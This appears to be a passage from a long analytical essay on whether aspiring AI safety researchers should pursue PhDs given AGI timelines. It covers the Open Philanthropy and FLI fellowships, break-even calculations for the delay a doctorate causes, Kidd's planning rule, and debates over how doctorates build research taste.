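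The class of April 2022 appears to have been the last, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have announced or explained the end of the programme. Shorter timelines and a lack of staff time are both possible explanations, but they are guesses. In 2021 there were 397 applicants for four or five places, and reviewing that many applications takes a lot of staff time for a programme that spends $1 million. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that Open Philanthropy was short of staff relative to its money.

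### The Vitalik Buterin fellowship

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, started its own doctoral fellowship in 2021 and named it after Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The financial terms in *Announcing the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety* (2021) closely matched Open Philanthropy's: tuition and fees, a stipend of up to $40,000 in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research costs. The first deadline, 29 October 2021, was also the same.

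The FLI and Open Philanthropy fellowships had different eligibility rules. FLI wanted people about to apply for doctorates, or existing students who would not otherwise have had money to work on existential safety. It offered to refund shortlisted candidates' application fees for up to five doctoral programmes. FLI's fellowship was therefore more likely than Open Philanthropy's to affect whether someone took a doctorate in AI safety.

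It also defined the subject more narrowly. A fellow's research must either analyse how AI could cause an existential catastrophe or be able to help reduce that risk to extremely low levels if it succeeds. Preventing self-driving cars from colliding does not qualify by itself, nor does making AI systems more capable. Applicants also need a place on a doctoral programme and a supervisor who will confirm support for their safety research.

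The terms were the same a year later, when two of the first fellows, Cynthia Chen and Zhijing Jin, advertised the 2023 round. FLI now promises five years of tuition and fees, with possible extensions. *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists fifteen winners: eight in the class of 2022, three in 2023, two in 2024 and two in 2025.

Fellows must also pledge to donate half their gross pay, including stock options and bonuses, to charity if they join a company that is racing to build AGI and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The pledge covers jobs taken within two years of completing the fellowship, including jobs on safety teams, and it names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. FLI considers such a move a net negative for humanity and wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest. Wanting such a community is a reason to fund universities regardless of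 how soon AGI arrives. The pledge also makes some of the best-known alternatives to an academic career much less attractive.

FLI will not take applications in autumn 2026. It describes this in *Fellowships* as a pause to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction, and gives no date for a decision. The pause also covers its postdoctoral fellowships and its doctoral fellowships in US–China AI governance. FLI does not mention timelines as a reason. If its main worry were the length of a doctorate, it could have kept the postdoctoral fellowships, which support people who have already finished one.

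FLI's introduction to its wider safety community still includes the argument that safety research may take decades, so it should start now. This resembles Ord's point about serial depth, although the wording may be several years old. FLI's last deadline for doctoral fellowship applications was 21 November 2025, so it was still offering five years of funding less than a year before the pause.

### What the fellows did next

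There seems to be no published count of what students in either programme went on to do. FLI says its fellows have advanced critical research and joined leading institutions, but gives no figures. It lists Jin as an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Three members of the 2022 class (Stephen Casper, Chen and Usman Anwar) co-wrote a paper on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. This is some evidence that fellows formed the kind of research community FLI wanted.

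A full count could come before many of the fellows finish their doctorates. A member of FLI's first class who started a doctorate in 2022 and took the median time would finish in 2028.

Even a complete list of fellows' careers would not show how the fellowship changed them. When Open Philanthropy chose Noam Brown in 2018, he had already helped create Libratus, the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker. Chris Maddison, in the same class, had been a founding member of the team behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Both would probably have had successful careers without the fellowship. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out, and check how many in each group were working on safety five or ten years later.

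### Academic standards and core alignment problems

Some alignment researchers object to funded doctorates for a different reason. They think no existing academic field is equipped to judge the ideas needed to solve the core problems, such as how to give a system far more capable than people the aims its designers intended. A doctoral student has to satisfy a supervisor and publish papers, and reviewers tend to reward a clear experimental result on a current model over years of confused work on a deeper problem. The student may therefore drift towards questions that produce papers.

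These critics do not think a supervisor's promise of support solves the problem, because academics have an incentive to tell funders what they want to hear. One critic, who knew something about roughly a dozen professors on FLI's list of sympathetic academics, guessed that only one or two of them would happily supervise truly exploratory work. Another accepted that a doctorate could suit a student who needs a steady income, but thought funding one was a very poor use of money for a funder looking for new approaches.

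Defenders of the doctorate reply that it can give people unusual freedom. With three to five years of guaranteed funding and a hands-off supervisor, a student has time to try two or more risky projects. Outside funding gives the supervisor less reason to steer the student towards topics covered by the department's other grants. Students who worry about losing sight of their original purpose can work near other safety researchers in Berkeley, Boston or London. Publishing also teaches them to explain their ideas to mainstream researchers. The obvious alternative, an unconditional stipend of one to three years, may leave a young researcher without a mentor or useful feedback.

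The estimate of one or two professors was a personal impression, and the critic asked for more data. As the critics would have predicted, the papers FLI lists from its fellows are mostly about current language models, including how to bypass their safeguards and how they behave in simulated societies. But a list of publications leaves out exploratory work that hasn't produced a paper, and many safety researchers think studying today's models is the best way to make future ones safe.

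Researchers' drift towards publishable topics would be a problem even if AGI were fifty years away. The critics wanted to give promising people several years without pressure to show results, which is nearly as long as a doctorate takes. A fellowship in which fellows are expected to finish a project within a few months would probably suit exploratory work even less than a doctorate does.

### What funders have said about timelines since 2022

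In 2025 Open Philanthropy wrote in *A Call for AI Safety Research* that "with transformative AI on the horizon" it saw an opportunity to accelerate technical research, and that it expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Grants could range from quick payments for access to AI models to seed money for new research organisations. It encouraged people to apply even if they had barely thought about the topics.

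Open Philanthropy continued to fund academics. It gave $12 million to FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, for a programme that FAR.AI describes in *Grantmaking*. The programme supports academics and independent researchers, including one at Berkeley who studies how to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess or Go better than any human. It has also funded MATS, the mentored research fellowship.

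In May 2026, a member of Coefficient Giving's staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the organisation had changed how it finds projects "as our AI timelines shorten". It now spends more of its effort identifying gaps, recruiting founders and helping them start quickly, because it had not received good applications to fill many of those gaps. This work takes more staff time per dollar than judging applications, so the organisation had to close one of its open calls. It expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work in 2026, over a hundred times what the AI Fellowship cost across all five classes.

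Here the funder gave shorter timelines as a reason for its decision, but the post does not mention doctorates. One could infer that a funder that wants founders soon will prefer people who are ready now, as Forethought's note on leverage would suggest. That does not explain why the AI Fellowship had ended four years earlier.

An advocate of reprogenetics, which would use reproductive technology to raise the intelligence of future children, says that funders have turned it down, replying several times that AGI is coming too soon for it to matter. This account is second-hand, and the advocate paraphrased the funders without naming them. Children take about twenty years to grow up, so a funder could reject reprogenetics on these grounds and still think a five-year doctorate worthwhile.

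Other funders continued to pay for academic training. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, invited applications for a doctoral fellowship. The foundation offered tuition plus up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, and renewed the award each year while the student remained in the doctorate and kept working on the subject.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller grants. Bergal, who had advertised Open Philanthropy's fellowship, also chaired this fund. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an average of about $37,000, which is far too little for a full American doctorate. But a small grant can also support someone who is already doing a doctorate, so the size of the grants is not evidence that the fund thought doctorates too slow.

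The ARM Fund, which aims to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, gives examples of grants to university researchers. One provided $200,000 in start-up funds for computing at David Krueger's research group, then at Cambridge. Another paid Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, $30,103 for nine months of independent safety research alongside his doctorate, so he could start safety work without leaving university.

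## An adviser's calculation of what the delay costs

In March 2023 Alex Lawsen, a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, published *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, which includes a numerical estimate of what a student might lose by spending time on a doctorate. He had first written it to answer someone's question and had kept linking to it. He wrote it quickly and spoke only for himself, though he guessed that his colleagues' typical view was similar.

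### A six-year delay

Lawsen took his probabilities from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The median date for AGI on the question he chose was July 2027, though forecasters gave it only a 7% chance of arriving during 2027. They gave a 25% chance that it would come before August 2024 and an 11% chance that it would not come before 2050.

His calculation uses two more of their figures, a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, then six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. A student planning a career can ignore the 9%, which leaves 91%. If nobody's work matters once AGI exists, a career that starts six years late keeps 41/91, or 45%, of its expected value. The student would break even if the delay made their later work 2.2 times as valuable (91/41, the break-even multiplier).

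Strictly, 45% is the chance that AGI will not have arrived when the delay ends. It equals the share of useful working years that the student keeps only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, assuming it hasn't arrived already, is the same every year. The Metaculus forecast had a long tail, so if AGI had not come by 2029, it might well take decades more. If we interpolate between Lawsen's figures and count years of work up to 2050, a student who started at once could expect about ten years before AGI, and one who waited could expect five or six. The student who waited would then keep 56–59% of the career's value, and the multiplier would fall to 1.7 or 1.8.

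### What the forecasters meant by AGI

Lawsen probably used Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human;
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which test common sense through ambiguous sentences;
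- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

According to Metaculus, a typical college-educated person could easily do all of this. A system could presumably do it too and still leave a lot of safety research for people. Lawsen thought work after AGI was very unlikely to be worthless, and later said this applied especially to Metaculus's definitions. Benjamin Todd, a reader of the post, agreed that the relevant deadline is when AI becomes an existential risk, regardless of when it meets someone's definition of AGI.

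The choice of forecast makes a big difference to the result. Three months before Lawsen's post, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used a Metaculus forecast with a median of 2039 and a 25% chance of arrival by 2030. On that forecast, a six-year delay from January 2023 keeps more than 75% of a career's value, and the break-even multiplier is below 1.34 instead of 2.2. (The nearer forecast hardly moved over the next two years: in August 2025 Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2027.)

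Lawsen didn't trust the Metaculus figures either, because he thought nobody could forecast this kind of question reliably. He concluded that people should spread their probabilities over a wider range of dates, which makes planning around the median even less sensible. In his example, the median falls before graduation, so a wider spread strengthens the case for a doctorate by making it more likely that AGI arrives after the student graduates. With a median of 2039, a wider spread weakens that case because it moves some of the probability to dates before the student finishes. Lawsen acknowledged that flatter distributions might put more weight on very early arrival, and that this counts against waiting.

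### Research during the doctorate

The calculation also counts doctoral students as doing no useful work, which Lawsen called "badly wrong". He compared a doctorate to an entry-level research job, although American students often spend their first year or two partly in classes. He cited Alex Turner's thesis and a paper Collin Burns published in the second year of his doctorate as examples of useful research by students. These examples show that some students do useful research, but not how much the average student produces.

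Lawsen did not work out how much this changes the result. The formula below, which is not from his post, gives an illustration. It assumes that a doctorate takes five years, that the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, and that work has no value once AGI arrives. In the formula, *s* is the chance that AGI has not arrived after five years, and *c* is the value of a year of doctoral work as a fraction of the value of a year of direct work.

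With a constant yearly chance, a fraction 1 − *s* of the work that someone can expect to do before AGI falls in the first five years, and the remaining *s* falls later. If a person who goes straight to work achieves 1 in total, a doctoral student achieves *c*(1 − *s*) during the degree and *s* times the multiplier *m* afterwards. The two routes are equally good when

*m* = [1 − *c*(1 − *s*)] / *s*

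| Median time to AGI | Chance of arrival each year | Chance of no AGI within five years (*s*) | Break-even multiplier, *c* = 0 | Break-even multiplier, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 18% | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 13% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 7% | 71% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 20 years | 3% | 84% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

If doctoral research is worth half as much as direct work, a student with a ten-year median needs the degree to make their later work about 20% better, while one with a two-year median needs it to make that work more than three times as good. If the research is worth as much as direct work (*c* = 1), the required multiplier is 1 on any timeline, so any lasting benefit from the training would justify the doctorate.

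The formula can also be written as *m* − 1 = (1 − *c*) × (1 − *s*)/*s*. The improvement the student needs is the fraction of their work lost during the doctorate, multiplied by the odds that AGI arrives before it ends. A relevant thesis topic reduces the first factor, and a shorter programme reduces the second. A doctorate of three and a half years, which is common in Europe, lowers the multiplier for a five-year median from 2.0 to 1.6 even if the student's research is worthless.

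Assuming a constant yearly chance is crude, and it overstates the loss from the delay for anyone whose forecast has a long tail, as it did with the Metaculus figures. The formula also ignores retirement, so it slightly understates the loss on long timelines. For a forty-year career and a median of twenty years, the multiplier at *c* = 0 should be about 1.3, not 1.2.

A doctorate has to produce a better researcher than five years of employment would have, because someone who takes a job instead will also learn a great deal in that time. On the other hand, the years the student gives up are the first and least productive of their working life. Lawsen said in the comments that a doctorate mostly cuts off these junior years rather than pushing the whole career back. If a graduate's first five years in a job are worth half as much as their later years, even a doctorate that yields no useful research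 needs only the multipliers in the *c* = 0.5 column.

None of this shows how much a doctorate improves someone's research, which people in the field dispute. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, for example, argues that the alternatives are usually much worse at training research leads.

### Reasons that have little to do with dates

Lawsen's main conclusion was that students should consider how well a particular doctorate suits them before worrying about timelines. Doctorates differ in how supportive the supervisor is, how much direction students get, how closely the research group works together and how many classes students have to take. Only some of the jobs people want afterwards require a doctorate. If a student skips a doctorate that their intended career requires, they enter a different career rather than the same one six years early. That career may be much better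 or much worse, and they will probably spend the first couple of years learning the basics.

He also thought many people shouldn't do a doctorate, whatever the timelines, because it can be extremely hard emotionally as well as intellectually. Many safety careers don't require one, so he thought it was a mistake to enrol without first checking whether you could go straight into the work. Students also can't be sure they'll be able to research something relevant to alignment, which matters more if there is little time to use general skills later.

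He warns that if AGI comes soon, it will more likely come from larger versions of today's leading systems, which are harder to study at a university than at a company because of the computing power they require. A student with short timelines may therefore have reason to go to a company both because there is less time and because the most relevant models are there. The formula includes only the lost time, unless the student also chooses a lower *c* to reflect poor access to the models.

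One reader had avoided a doctorate a few years earlier, largely because industry paid more, and was now an independent researcher. He thought that choosing for himself which skills to learn had been worth it, but he found it harder to develop rigour and publish papers. He also worried that his lack of prestige would hinder some of his plans.

### Should shorter timelines mean fewer doctorates?

Tristan Cook, a research analyst at the Center on Long-Term Risk, agreed with Lawsen that students shouldn't plan around a median or defer entirely to Metaculus, and that personal fit matters. But he did not think this showed that the decision hardly depends on timelines. He argued that the community has some ideal number of people doing doctorates, and that this number had very plausibly fallen because most forecasts of AGI had moved closer over the previous few years. One could describe this as a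 higher bar for personal fit, so that a student who would narrowly have chosen a doctorate before should now choose something else.

Lawsen replied that his conclusion followed from two claims, that timelines don't change the expected value of the options much and that personal fit changes it enormously. He suspected that Cook rejected the first claim, and Cook confirmed this. Lawsen also doubted that a community should decide what proportion of its members should be in each career and then assign people accordingly, but he admitted that he hadn't argued for this view. Cook said that an adviser who thinks timelines are long enough for a doctorate should tell students how the advice would change if timelines were shorter. His own timelines were relatively short, and he guessed that the post would push slightly more people into doctorates.

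Judging by the table, each of them seems to be right over a different range. When the median falls from twenty years to ten, the multiplier at *c* = 0 rises only from 1.2 to 1.4, and a good or bad supervisor could easily matter more. When the median falls from five years to two, the multiplier rises from 2.0 to 5.7. Few people can be confident that a doctorate will make them nearly six times as effective, however well it suits them. Across the whole range, Cook is also right about students on the margin, since any rise in the multiplier will change the best choice for somebody. His argument does not require central planning, because each student can apply the higher bar to their own case.

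In 2022 Cook had modelled a similar choice for funders and for people building their own abilities. In his alternative model, which he thought more applicable to individuals and teams, people divide their effort between building capacity, for example by training, and "crunching", or using their existing capacity to reduce risk directly. He compared a short forecast, with a median of 2027, to one with a median of 2039, and estimated how much better people would do if they changed their plans after changing their minds about the forecast. He measured this by the chance that AGI goes well, with a discount for later dates.

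A complete change of mind about timelines produced a gain of about 20% in one direction and 40% in the other. A change of less than 10 percentage points in confidence in short timelines produced almost no gain. (In his summary, Cook assigns the larger gain to people who move from medium to short timelines, but in his analysis he finds more to gain for people who are wrongly confident in short ones.) The figures depend on Cook's guesses about things like how quickly extra spending becomes less effective, and he said he was less confident in these figures than in his earlier results on spending. Still, the pattern fits the decision about a doctorate. A student can mostly ignore small changes in forecasts, but should reconsider their plans if they become convinced that AGI is twelve years closer than they thought.

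### Early work in a growing field

Todd's objection was that Lawsen's figure of 45% understated the urgency. The calculation assumes that a year of work is equally valuable whenever someone does it before AGI, but Todd thought earlier years were worth more. He estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year, and that if timelines were short it would still be growing by 10–20% or more when the danger arrived. Someone who recruits people a year earlier gives the community another year to grow from a larger base. He concluded that an extra year of labour in 2023 was worth 3 to 10 times as much as one ten years later. (Growth of 10–20% a year gives 2.6 to 6.2 over a decade, so his range needs slightly faster growth.)

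A field that grows by 10% a year is 1.61 times as large after five years. If the value of a year's work falls in proportion, work done after a five-year doctorate is worth about 62% as much as the same work done today. The multiplier for a ten-year median then rises from 1.4 to 2.3 if doctoral research is worthless, and from 1.2 to 1.6 if it is worth half as much as direct work. The second rise is smaller because the student does the doctoral research early, when work is worth more.

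Later figures partly support Todd's growth estimate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 1,100 full-time equivalent staff in AI safety, up from its author's estimate of 400 in 2022. That is growth of 40% a year, though the later count includes more organisations. Using the same method for every year, the analysis found that technical staff grew by 21% a year. This is probably too low, because the method assumes that every organisation has always been its present size, which overstates the field's earlier size.

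Putting 21% into the formula would raise the ten-year multiplier at *c* = 0 to 3.7. But a growing field doesn't necessarily make each year's research less valuable than the previous year's. In Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model, early and late work are worth the same. Todd's calculation works only if early work increases what other people can do later. That is plausible for someone who recruits and trains researchers, but less so for someone who writes papers that few people use.

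For research itself, Todd relied on what Ord called serial depth, the effect that a hundred people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten years. But a doctoral student working on one of the early steps is already contributing at the right time.

Todd's last argument was that the community can have more impact if timelines are short, so people should act as if timelines are shorter than they think. Someone who considered AGI within ten years, a medium timeline and a longer one equally likely might want 70% of the community to focus on the first and 15% on each of the others. Some people would still build skills for the long term, but fewer than usual. The conclusion depends on the assumption that work is worth more if timelines are short, which Forethought later questioned.

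Lawsen replied that his calculation had left out other things, several of which favour later work. Just before AGI arrives, people will have a much clearer picture of what it looks like. Research leads may also become more valuable as the field grows, if most newcomers are junior and need direction. Todd accepted that work could become more valuable closer to AGI and said he should have mentioned it. He still thought that the probability someone gives to AGI within ten years could change how much they should invest in training, even though a change in their median from 25 years to 20 would not.

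Leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one, so a student whose timelines suddenly shorten can quit. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* recommends treating the degree as a trial, and its author decided before enrolling to reconsider later and leave if it wasn't working. The option to quit makes starting less risky, but only if some warning comes in time. Lawsen pointed out that if a student's timelines shorten because AGI has arrived, it is too late to switch, whereas someone who took a job can respond to news that AGI is further away. He wasn't sure which of these effects was larger.

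### Kidd's rule

Ryan Kidd of MATS offered a way to choose between plans in a 2023 post, *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. He had seen many people enter the field, become convinced that AGI was near and dangerous, and drop everything for research that might pay off quickly. Kidd thought many of them lacked the skills or experience to contribute much on that timescale. He suggested four steps:

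1. Write down how likely AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. For each date, write down what you would do if you were certain of it.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI came on its date.
4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of that date, and work towards the plan with the highest score.

"Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value. The exercise makes people think about whether they could contribute in the scenario that worries them most. Kidd said that a doctorate in a top laboratory probably makes most people much better at some aspects of research, so a student planning for 2032 or 2042 might well choose one.

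The trouble is that the rule counts the value of a plan only on the date it was made for. An invented example shows what can go wrong. A student gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to the three dates and compares a job with a doctorate:

| | 2027 | 2032 | 2042 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Impact of the job | 3 | 2 | 2 | |
| Job, probability × impact | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.30 |
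| Impact of the doctorate | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | |
| Doctorate, probability × impact | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2.05 |

The job is the best plan for 2027, with a score of 0.9. The doctorate is the best plan for 2032 and 2042, with scores of 1.0 and 0.9, so under Kidd's rule the student would choose the doctorate. But the student will have only one career, and it will have some value whichever date turns out to be right. Over all three dates, the values add up to 2.30 for the job and 2.05 for the doctorate, so the student should take the job.

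The rule can also wrongly favor the job. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the job is worth 3, 1 and 1, and the doctorate is worth 0.5, 3 and 3.5. The job's top score is 1.2 and the doctorate's is 1.05, so the rule picks the job, even though the doctorate has the higher total, 2.15 against 1.80.

The result can depend on how many dates the student writes down. Kidd said people could use more dates for finer estimates. If the student in the table replaces 2032 with 2031 and 2033, each with a probability of 0.2 and the same impacts, the doctorate's top score drops from 1.0 to 0.9 and it ties with the job. Yet neither the world nor the student's beliefs have materially changed, and the totals are still 2.30 and 2.05.

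Kidd partly allowed for this. The "~" in his title means "approximately", and he suggested that risk-averse people might choose a plan that has some impact on all three dates. But even someone indifferent to risk should add up the value over every date, because that sum is the expected impact. Kidd wrote the post in half an hour after a few hours' thought. Replacing his last step with the sum would keep the useful part of the exercise.

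Some of his readers questioned the estimates people would put into the rule. One had met many aspiring researchers who had chosen a doctorate, saying they would have almost no impact if timelines were short. The reader thought they underestimated what they could do quickly, especially outside research, and relied too much on published forecasts. Another thought people overestimate how long they need to train, since a few newcomers had made useful contributions within a year, though these newcomers generally had a background in machine learning already. Such errors matter a great deal in the table above, where the doctorate would have won easily by either method if the student had thought the job would be worth only 1 on each date.

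Another reader pointed out that the choice of plan affects how much someone learns. A person who acts as if they were certain of one date has no reason to look for evidence about timelines, or about how useful they would be on other dates. The reader argued that revisiting a plan often isn't enough if following it produces little new information. One reader suggested doing a short research project before applying for doctorates, through an internship or by publishing something. This would provide new information by testing whether the student is good at research.

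### Aiming beyond the shortest timeline

In an 80,000 Hours interview with Qureshi (2026), recorded on 7 May, Todd returned to the question of which date to plan for. In his fastest scenario, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows in about 2028 to 2030. In the middle one, bottlenecks delay that automation until the early 2030s. In the slowest, the current approach reaches its limits and progress stalls, potentially for several decades.

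In 2023 Todd had mostly stressed urgency, but he now gave more weight to how much a young person's ability can grow. He said someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential position in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so it could be worth gambling that AGI won't come first. But he also thought AI safety becomes less neglected over time, so each person who works on it makes less difference. He concluded that most people should plan for AGI arriving slightly later than in the shortest scenario, while established people, whose abilities are growing more slowly, can concentrate on the shortest one.

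The best year to aim for is the one in which the product of a person's ability and leverage is highest. Todd said it is where the rising curve of ability crosses the falling curve of leverage, but that point depends on the units in which the curves are drawn. If a person's ability grows by 30% in a year and leverage falls by 15%, the product rises by about 10%, so they would have more impact if AGI came a year later. Once their ability is growing by only 10% a year, with leverage still falling by 15%, the product falls by about 6%. They should then weight each year by the chance that AGI arrives in it, as Kidd's rule does for its three dates.

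An American doctorate may be too slow for Todd's middle scenario. A student who starts in autumn 2026 and finishes in the median time will graduate in mid-2032, when companies in that scenario may already have automated AI research. That student is relying partly on the slowest scenario, or on doing useful research before graduating. A three-year European doctorate started at the same time would end in 2029.

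## The dispute over whether research leads need a doctorate

A break-even multiplier shows how much a doctorate would have to improve someone's later work, but prospective students still have to guess whether it would. A master's student in AI at the University of Amsterdam raised this problem in a forum question, *How should my timelines influence my career choice?* After recent progress in AI, the student had come to expect a roughly 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years. The student had planned to take a doctorate in a safety-relevant subject and become a research scientist, but was now considering engineering, which seemed to need much less training.

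The student enjoyed research more than engineering, and thought the answer depended on personal fit and two comparisons. One was between an engineer and a researcher in the last years before human-level AI. The other was between an engineer in one year and a researcher in five or six years.

Most people who replied gave general advice, and nobody estimated either of the student's comparisons. One pointed out that doctoral students can contribute to safety before they graduate. Another suggested applying to safety organisations and doctoral programmes at the same time, taking a job if offered one, and otherwise building skills in the doctorate while reapplying. Someone else recommended the option that would make it easier to switch to the other later.

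The student's own forecast was a weak reason to change plans. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, there is about a 24% chance that human-level AI arrives in the six years before the doctorate would end. To break even, the degree would have to make the student's later work about 26% better, or 13% better if doctoral research is worth half as much as direct work. So the decision depended mainly on what a doctorate teaches.

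### How people learn to choose research questions

Charlie Rogers-Smith's 2022 careers guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, separates research leads from research contributors, who carry out projects that other people propose. He copied most of this passage from a careers *FAQ* by Shah (2021), a safety researcher at DeepMind. Leads in experimental work did not strictly need a doctorate, but most had one. DeepMind required one for research scientists, though not for research engineers. Even at organisations with no such rule, most people who chose and led projects seemed to have doctorates. The guide attributes this to the research skills that doctorates teach, which are hard to learn elsewhere.

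Rogers-Smith thought people disagreed about doctorates mainly because they disagreed about how well doctorates train research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and secondarily because they disagreed about timelines. He thought a doctorate looked bad if AGI was five years away, because the student would probably do no useful work, but that this was less of a problem if AGI was fifteen years away. On the Amsterdam student's question about switching, he said that research experience looks good on most engineering applications, whereas engineering experience helps less with doctoral applications, which depend on publications and references.

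*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, describes how a doctorate might develop research taste. The opinions are mainly those of Adam Gleave, who took his doctorate at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI. He says it can easily take six months to test an idea by experiment, so someone working alone might learn from two ideas a year. An experienced mentor can often tell at once whether an idea is promising, so a student who proposes one every week gets far more feedback and hears the reasoning behind it.

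Gleave advises students to learn to predict the judgements of other professors, postdocs and senior students as well as their supervisor's. He expects that they will eventually disagree with their supervisor about some projects, and takes this as a sign that they are becoming research leads. Learning from several people also reduces the risk that a student will pick up one mentor's mistakes, since a mentor's quick verdict is only a prediction.

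He thinks independent research is a worse way to learn research taste because most independent researchers have no mentor. They have to develop each idea until they can see for themselves whether it works. This is less of a problem in mechanistic interpretability, where experiments can be quick, than in fields where projects take longer or give little empirical feedback. He thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. Working alone also makes it harder to stay motivated.

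A job at an AI company or safety organisation usually solves the problem of isolation, but the employer often chooses the research questions. Gleave thinks engineers at companies often learn faster than doctoral students how to build and run experiments, so a year or two in such a job can be a good start even for a future lead. These engineers get less practice at deciding what to investigate.

His claim is therefore narrower than his title. He says a doctorate isn't the best preparation for most safety jobs, and that working as an engineer at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a doctorate in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. He also admits that doctorates do very little to teach students to judge whether a result would matter for safety, unless the people around them care about the subject. He recommends filling this gap with safety conferences, internships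 and time at a safety research hub.

### Slow feedback and thin supervision

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* agrees that a doctorate can build research taste, and lists this among the good reasons to take one, but disputes how often students get the mentoring that Gleave describes. In the author's experience of a German programme, projects last months or years, and students learn whether their work succeeded long after they finish it. They often work alone and may meet their supervisor once a week. The supervisor has many students on different topics and may not be an expert in each student's area. Companies and nonprofits typically offer more frequent contact with a manager and a team to learn from, though a great mentor matters more than the type of employer.

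A weekly meeting is more frequent than Gleave's minimum, so the stronger part of this complaint is about the supervisor's expertise. A supervisor who doesn't know the area can't reliably steer a student away from dead ends, and Gleave claims this guidance is the main advantage of a doctorate.

One of Gleave's readers, who had a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, guessed that developing and evaluating research programmes usually takes up less than 1% of a student's working time. Another said that many doctorates teach bad methods and obscure writing, and that almost any other job would be better preparation than working under a supervisor who lacks skill or integrity. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such supervisors, but said that even without an outstanding supervisor, a doctorate teaches people to compare results with a baseline, repeat experiments with different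 random seeds and report confidence intervals. He often finds that safety research by people with neither a doctorate nor close mentoring lacks these habits. This is a good argument against working unsupervised, but a well-run research team could presumably teach the same habits in much less than five years.

Limited computing power can slow a student's learning too. In the comments on *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, its author called this a medium-sized problem. Academics can try out an idea on a model with about 7 billion parameters, but they then need somebody with a larger budget to like the result enough to test it at scale. Work on interpretability, benchmarks, theory and ways to make models misbehave is less affected. Even so, the author regularly thought of experiments but lacked the computing power to run them. If people develop taste by having ideas and watching most of them fail,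 students who can't run their experiments have fewer chances to develop it.

### Companies as places to train

One commenter on Gleave's post called academia the only system that would produce high-quality researchers at scale over the next few years, but worried that academics willing to supervise safety students were leaving for industry. Another replied that they would bet on companies training many more alignment researchers than universities would, though they weren't happy about it.

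The first commenter asked whether companies would train people with only a bachelor's degree or retrain people who already had master's degrees and doctorates. The answer affects what the bet would prove, because a university and a company could both take credit for someone who finished a doctorate and then learned alignment on the job. Other readers replied that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people without doctorates, usually with some earlier experience, and gave them at least some mentoring. One of these readers had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after publishing machine learning papers largely unaided, and had spent a lot of time there on their own research directions with advice from their manager and other researchers. This reader warned against generalising from such an unusual case.

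A participant in the exchange also challenged Gleave, claiming that five years as a research engineer teaches research skills about as well as most doctorates, and probably somewhat better. Neither side had data. Because the claim compares five years in each role, it doesn't show that people can become research leads any faster at a company. The engineer's advantage would be producing more useful work during those years.

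### Applying now and leaving later

Someone unsure whether to do a doctorate can apply and decide later. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* makes this case to junior safety researchers without firm plans, particularly those finishing a short research programme. Written for people who might start in autumn 2025, it estimates that applications take between a few days and a few weeks of work, plus about $80 in fees per application. Successful applicants then have most of a year to decide whether to start. The author had applied the year before while unsure about a doctorate and grew quite excited about it over the following months, but still might not do one.

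The author also argues that students can quit if timelines shorten, but warns that leaving may upset the supervisor and cause problems for other people in the safety community. The reminder that students can leave helped persuade at least one reader, who had vaguely assumed that doctorates take far too long and provide too little computing power.

Leaving a doctorate early saves time but gives up much of what Gleave values. He advises students to spend their first year or two improving their technical skills, often on other people's ideas, and then move to their own. A student who follows this advice and leaves after two years will mostly have built technical skills, which a company might have taught better.

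The application cycle adds further delay. Someone who applies in December 2026 will normally start in autumn 2027 and, if they take the median time for an American doctorate, graduate in 2033. They can do other work while they wait to start, so they may lose little time, but a student who is relying on graduating before advanced AI arrives should count the years from the start date rather than the application date.

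### Is a threefold gain worth five years?

Gleave and colleagues estimate that becoming a research lead takes around five years, and say this looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within that time. If transformative AI is ten years away, they argue, a person would still have about five years to work as a lead.

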